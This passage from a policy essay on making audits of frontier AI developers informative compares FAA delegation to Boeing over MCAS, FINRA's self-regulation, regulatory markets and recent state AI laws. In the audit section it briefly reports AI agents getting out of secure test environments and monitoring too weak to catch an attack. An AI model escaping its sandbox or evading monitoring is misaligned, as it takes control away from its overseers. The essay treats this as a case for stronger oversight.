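where *g* is the extra profit it makes in a year by being lenient, *d* is the chance that the government catches it that year, and *V* is what its licence is worth. Suppose that leniency brings in $10 million a year and the licence is worth $200 million. The government then needs at least a 5 percent chance each year of catching a lenient regulator. For self-driving cars, one of Hadfield's own examples, crash statistics would probably do that. Biological weapons are much harder, since a regulator could run feeble tests for ten years without anyone dying. The government would have to repeat some of the tests itself, so it would still need testers of the kind UK AISI employs, though perhaps fewer of them.

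Private regulators of frontier AI would also have very few customers. If three regulators shared the five or so American frontier developers, losing one client could cost a regulator half or all of its income. Officials might hesitate to suspend a regulator because its clients would have only two others to choose from. Hadfield says the design needs enough scale for real competition. Hiring software or medical chatbots might provide that scale, but frontier models may not.

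### What Boeing checked for itself

The FAA has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers do some of its certification work, because it can't hire enough engineers to do it all. From 2009, Boeing chose the employees who would act for the FAA, and they reported to Boeing managers. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. An FAA office of just over 40 people supervised about 1,500 Boeing employees in this role.

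The fatal fault was in software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's input. Boeing first designed it for rare high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the horizontal part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS used one sensor at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

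The FAA had seen the earlier version of MCAS. The inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the training officials. Airline manuals therefore left out MCAS, and pilots had to deal with software they had never heard of.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. A House of Representatives investigation, which reported in 2020, found that several Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents said they felt undue pressure.

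Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each employee who acts for it, and the law penalises managers who put pressure on them. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's path without the pilot's input. The FAA also has to check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of certain new and critical features. These reforms address the right problems, but an expert panel that Congress required reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against employees who act for the FAA.

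The internal teams that the accord calls for will be in a similar position, because the developer employs them and controls their careers. Late changes are also a danger, because a developer may assess a model and then train it further or connect it to new tools. Under the Illinois act, the developer must publish a new report if it has "substantially modified" the model, but the developer's own framework describes how it decides whether it has done so. Boeing made a comparable judgment about MCAS.

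### A self-regulator that works better

American stockbrokers have been under supervised self-regulation since the 1930s. Their current regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), is a private body that covers more than 3,000 firms. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Hadfield explains that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees how FINRA is run and must approve any rule it adopts.

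FINRA avoids Boeing's worst problem because its inspectors don't work for the firms they inspect. It also publishes brokers' disciplinary histories, which outsiders have used to judge how well the system works. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA has also missed large frauds. Its own 2009 review found that at least five sources had warned FINRA about Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors about $7 billion.

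That is a mixed record, and no one can say how stockbroking would have done under the SEC alone. It is better than Boeing's mainly because problems get noticed. Customers complain when they lose money, the SEC can step in, and researchers can count the offenders.

According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton might let the AI industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. It could resemble FINRA, which Clayton knows well, having chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020. But FINRA has its powers because Congress made membership compulsory and gave the SEC authority over it. A body set up under the accord could only expel a member, which could then continue training models.

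Even if a law authorized it, an AI self-regulator would need a capable government agency to oversee it. In 2024, in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private body may hold. An AI self-regulator that ordered a developer to withdraw a model would probably face the same objection. FINRA also has thousands of members, so no single firm dominates it, whereas an AI body would have about half a dozen rival members, any of which could threaten to leave.

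### What makes an audit informative

Outsiders learn something from an audit only if the auditor can see the evidence, has no reason to hide a bad result, and can report the findings to someone able to act on them.

| | What the checker can see | Who chooses and pays the checker | Who can read the result | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Materials "reasonably necessary", under the developer's security rules | The developer | The public and the state, with redactions | A possible fine |
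| California SB 813 | Whatever the developer agrees to | The developer, if it wants an audit | Nobody outside has a right to it | It may count in a lawsuit |
| White House accord | No published terms | The developer | The board committee | The board should have it fixed |
| Regulatory markets | Whatever the private regulator requires | The developer, from a licensed group | The government, if it asks | Penalties for the developer |
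| FINRA | Members' records, on demand | Members pay compulsory fees | The public can see disciplinary records | Fines, suspension or expulsion |

An auditor who reads only a company's policies can't tell whether they work in practice. OpenAI's policies would have described secure test environments, but an auditor would have needed the monitoring records to learn that agents were getting out of them. Anthropic has proposed better access terms than Illinois's for a federal law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under its proposal, an evaluator would get the developer's unredacted risk report, access to its most capable models and reasonable answers to relevant questions.

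The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial that the researchers ran with the state regulator at 473 factories. For about half of the factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings repeated. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories went on to pollute less. The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show which one mattered most. Factory smoke is also much easier to measure than the risk from a frontier model. But Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running its AI law, and it could collect auditors' fees the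 same way and assign the auditors itself.

A redacted public report lets outsiders compare developers, but the state should get the full version because it has to decide whether the redactions hide anything serious. Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator would say publicly whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims. It could not disclose confidential information but would otherwise be largely free to publish. This would make it hard for a developer to advertise a favourable audit while keeping its contents secret, as HireVue did.

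A developer that can ignore a bad audit won't take the next one seriously. The law could require it to fix the faults by a set date, and bar it from releasing new models if it doesn't. A yearly audit would be far too slow to catch an attack like the one on Hugging Face, so outside assessors would still need to issue the urgent warnings that some federal bills require. But an auditor could have discovered months earlier that OpenAI's monitoring was too weak to detect such an attack.
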